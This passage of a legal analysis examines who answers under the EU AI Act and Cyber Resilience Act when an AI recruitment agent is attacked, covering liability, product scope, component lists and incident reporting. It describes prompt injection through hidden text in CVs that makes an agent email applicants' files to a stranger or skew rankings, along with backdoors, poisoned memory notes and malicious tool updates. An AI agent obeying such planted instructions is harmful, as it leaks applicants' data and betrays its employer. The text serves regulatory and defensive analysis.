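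A model's developer may update it without asking the agent's provider. Article 25(1) also applies to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. Read literally, this provision could make a developer the provider of someone else's agent if it replaces the model used by that agent. An authority would more likely hold the existing provider responsible for choosing a service that updates automatically. If a provider can fix the model version in its contract, it avoids this uncertainty and decides when to rerun its tests.

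### Do the duties follow control?

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act demands little of deployers, who have "perhaps the greatest ability" to control an agent in use. They consider only two deployer duties relevant to an agent's performance, monitoring and keeping logs. Yet performance depends on the agent's tools, permissions and operating environment, many of which deployers choose. In the recruitment example, the employer decides whether the agent's account can open every employee's file, but Article 15(5) does not bind the employer.

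Gardhouse and colleagues slightly understate the employer's duties, since following instructions and assigning competent people also affect security. The best reply to them, though, is that a provider can often prevent a mistake for all its customers at once. Its software can reject an account that has too many rights, or refuse to run any tool outside an approved list. Few personnel departments could judge whether a tool server is safe. If the law made each of them responsible, vendors could sell loosely configured agents and blame the customer afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves note that software companies in the United States have shifted risk management onto users. They also think model developers arguably have far more leverage over misuse than deployers do.

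This reply is convincing for an agent with a fixed set of connections. It is weaker for a platform where the employer can attach any tool and write its own instructions, because no provider can test every combination. Whether the party with the legal duty has enough control to fulfil it also depends on the attack.

| Attack | Best placed to prevent it | Who answers under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
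| Theft of the model's weights | The model's developer | The developer, if the model has systemic risk |
| A backdoor planted through web data | The model's developer | Mainly the agent's provider |
| Instructions hidden in a CV | The provider | The provider |
| A malicious update to a free tool server | Whoever installed it | The provider if it installed the tool; otherwise it depends on the instructions and on Article 25 |
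| Theft of personnel files through an account with too many rights | The employer and the provider | The provider, and the employer if it ignored the instructions |

The mismatch between responsibility and control is worst for backdoors, because the provider is responsible for data it never saw and may be unable to inspect the model. Holding the provider responsible still has some use, since it can limit what a compromised model can do. For excessive permissions, the mismatch is smaller than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest, provided the provider's instructions for use are specific. If they are vague, an employer can do real damage by connecting a powerful account to the agent, without clearly breaching Article 26 or changing the system enough to become its provider.

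### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware products together with their remote data processing. Whether an agent is such a product depends mainly on how the customer gets it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software qualifies only if the user downloads, installs or otherwise receives it and can operate it "on their side". Software that runs remotely for users regularly falls outside the CRA.

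The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) can cover some of an installed product's cloud processing as well as the product itself. Under Recital 11, remote processing is in scope if the manufacturer designed the software for it, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. Cloud services that others develop outside the manufacturer's responsibility are not covered. The table shows how this applies to different versions of the recruitment agent.

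| How the employer gets the agent | Covered by the CRA? |
|---|---|
| It opens a website that the provider runs | Usually not |
| It installs the whole agent, including the model | Yes, with the model as a component |
| It installs an app that needs the provider's own cloud service | Yes, including that service |
| It installs an app that calls another company's hosted model | The app is, but probably not the hosted model |
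| It builds the agent only for its own staff | No, because nobody supplies it on the market |

Two agents with the same tools and weaknesses can therefore face different laws because one runs in a browser. On 27 July 2026, the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the CRA, with practical examples. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

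### How one product can satisfy both laws

Article 12 of the CRA lets a high-risk AI system that is also a covered product count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1–12)*, a reprint of the opening chapter, gives three conditions:

- the product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of the CRA's Annex I;
- the manufacturer's processes meet the requirements in Part II, which concern how it handles vulnerabilities;
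- the EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The last condition keeps Article 12 from making compliance much easier. A provider's declaration has to show that it reached the Article 15 level of cybersecurity, so a provider that secures its passwords and updates but ignores hidden instructions in CVs cannot count as compliant. The recital that explains the rule, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also limits the benefit to requirements that the declaration covers and says the risk assessment should consider risks to an AI system's cyber resilience. Recital 77 of the AI Act lists data poisoning and adversarial attacks among those risks.

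The 2026 amendment copied this link into the AI Act as Article 42(3), probably without changing its substance. The new wording omits "in so far as", which could suggest that any declaration is enough, but the paragraph still requires a product to meet the conditions in Article 12. In recital 19, the European Parliament and Council also explain that they wanted to make the link more visible without affecting how the two laws interact.

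The CRA can still help secure agents, because its essential requirements include protection against unauthorised access, a limited attack surface and measures that reduce the impact of an incident. These are the conventional controls that the draft AI standard may leave out. A provider that applies both laws would have to consider the model's weaknesses as well as the agent's access to the employer's database. It normally needs only one assessment. According to Jugel, products under both laws follow the AI Act's procedure by default, though some that the CRA classes as important or critical must follow the CRA's.

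The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard for the CRA came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 are in preparation. This standard sets general principles for managing security from design to the end of a product's life, and standards for particular types of product will add detail. Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment agents.

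### Components under the CRA

The CRA requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, including open-source components that nobody sells. They must also draw up a software bill of materials, which lists the components in the product. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must report it to the component's maker or maintainer. These component duties are more specific than anything in Article 15(5).

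The list of components must cover only top-level dependencies, the packages that the product uses directly. LiteLLM was often installed because another package needed it, so a minimal list might have omitted it. A careful provider would list every package with its exact version, so that it could also check within minutes whether a newly reported attack affects its agent.

The CRA generally does not cover developers of free components. Under recital 18, supplying an open-source component for others to build into their products counts as making it available on the market only if its original manufacturer makes money from it. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties. As under the AI Act, the company that sells the finished product must do most of the checking. If the agent is only a web service, the CRA's component rules do not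 apply to it, even if it uses the same packages.

### Reporting one hijacked agent

Suppose a recruiter discovers in January 2028 that hidden text in a CV made the agent email eighty applicants' files to a stranger. The employer runs the agent on its own server, so both laws apply.

If the employer identifies a serious incident, Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it must take over the provider's reporting duty. A serious incident leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The file leak probably belongs in the last group, because data protection is a fundamental right.

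A doctored CV that only moved its author to the top of the list is a harder case. It is unfair to the other applicants, but the employer may not have breached any EU obligation towards them. This is the most typical attack on a recruitment agent, so such attacks might never come to the attention of an authority under the AI Act.

The CRA instead covers the product's security. According to Constantin, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

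| | AI Act | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A serious incident | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security |
| Who reports | The provider, after the employer has alerted it | The manufacturer, here the same company |
| Who receives it | The market surveillance authority | The national response team and ENISA |
| Deadline | Usually 15 days at most | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification |
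| When the duty starts for this agent | In practice, 2 December 2027 | 11 September 2026 |

The AI Act sets shorter deadlines for reporting deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. If the company that trained the model also developed the agent, it sends its report to the AI Office, while national authorities still supervise the employer. Two authorities might then investigate the same hijacking.

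The CRA's reporting rule is also hard to apply to prompt injection. Every language model is vulnerable to it to some degree, so a strict reading might require a report each time a sentence hidden in an applicant's CV works. A more sensible reading is that the manufacturer must report a specific weakness, such as one that lets text in a CV determine who receives an email. If the weakness is in another company's hosted model, the manufacturer could argue that it is not in its own product. That argument fails if the app gave the model an unrestricted email tool, because the app is part of the product.

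If the provider hosts the agent, the CRA usually does not apply. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's security law for organisations in important sectors, covers cloud providers of at least medium size. For significant incidents, it also requires a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A small company that hosts its own recruitment agent may fall under neither law. If the hijacking happened in January 2027, before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, that company might have only data protection duties.

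Banks are another exception because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to manage the risks of their technology and its suppliers, and to report major incidents. A bank that lets an outside vendor's agent assess loan applications therefore has extensive security duties as a deployer, so the objection of Gardhouse and colleagues is weaker in that sector. The AI Act also treats a bank that follows financial rules on internal governance as meeting its monitoring duty.

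### What would settle who answers for a hijacking

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, Article 25 and substantial modification. A few examples would answer most of the open questions about agents. These could include an employer that connects an agent to a payroll database, a developer that replaces an agent's model overnight and an agent that stores a false note from a stranger. For each example, the Commission would need to state whether the change is a substantial modification and who must repeat the security tests.

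The finished cybersecurity standard could require providers to list every tool and permission they have assessed. The employer would then know, before connecting something new, whether doing so would make the employer the provider. To stop providers from keeping the list unreasonably short, the Commission could clarify that an ordinary connection for the agent's purpose, such as a common calendar, counts as foreseeable even if the provider did not list it.

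The Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission must give guidance on how the CRA interacts with other EU legislation, as the CRA itself requires. The Commission could use the example of an installed agent that calls another company's hosted model to clarify whether the manufacturer must report a weakness in that model. It could also explain what a declaration of conformity must include about prompt injection for the product to count as meeting Article 15.

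Even with clear rules, an investigator has to establish what the agent read, which account it used and who granted the access. The AI Act requires the provider and the employer to keep only the logs under their own control, and for a hosted agent the provider may hold nearly all of them. The six-month minimum retention period is also short for an agent with a long memory. If an applicant plants a false note in January and someone notices the skewed rankings in September, the record of who planted it may already have been deleted. The contract should give the employer access to the logs and, as far as data protection law allows, require that the origin of each stored note be kept for as long as the agent can use the note.
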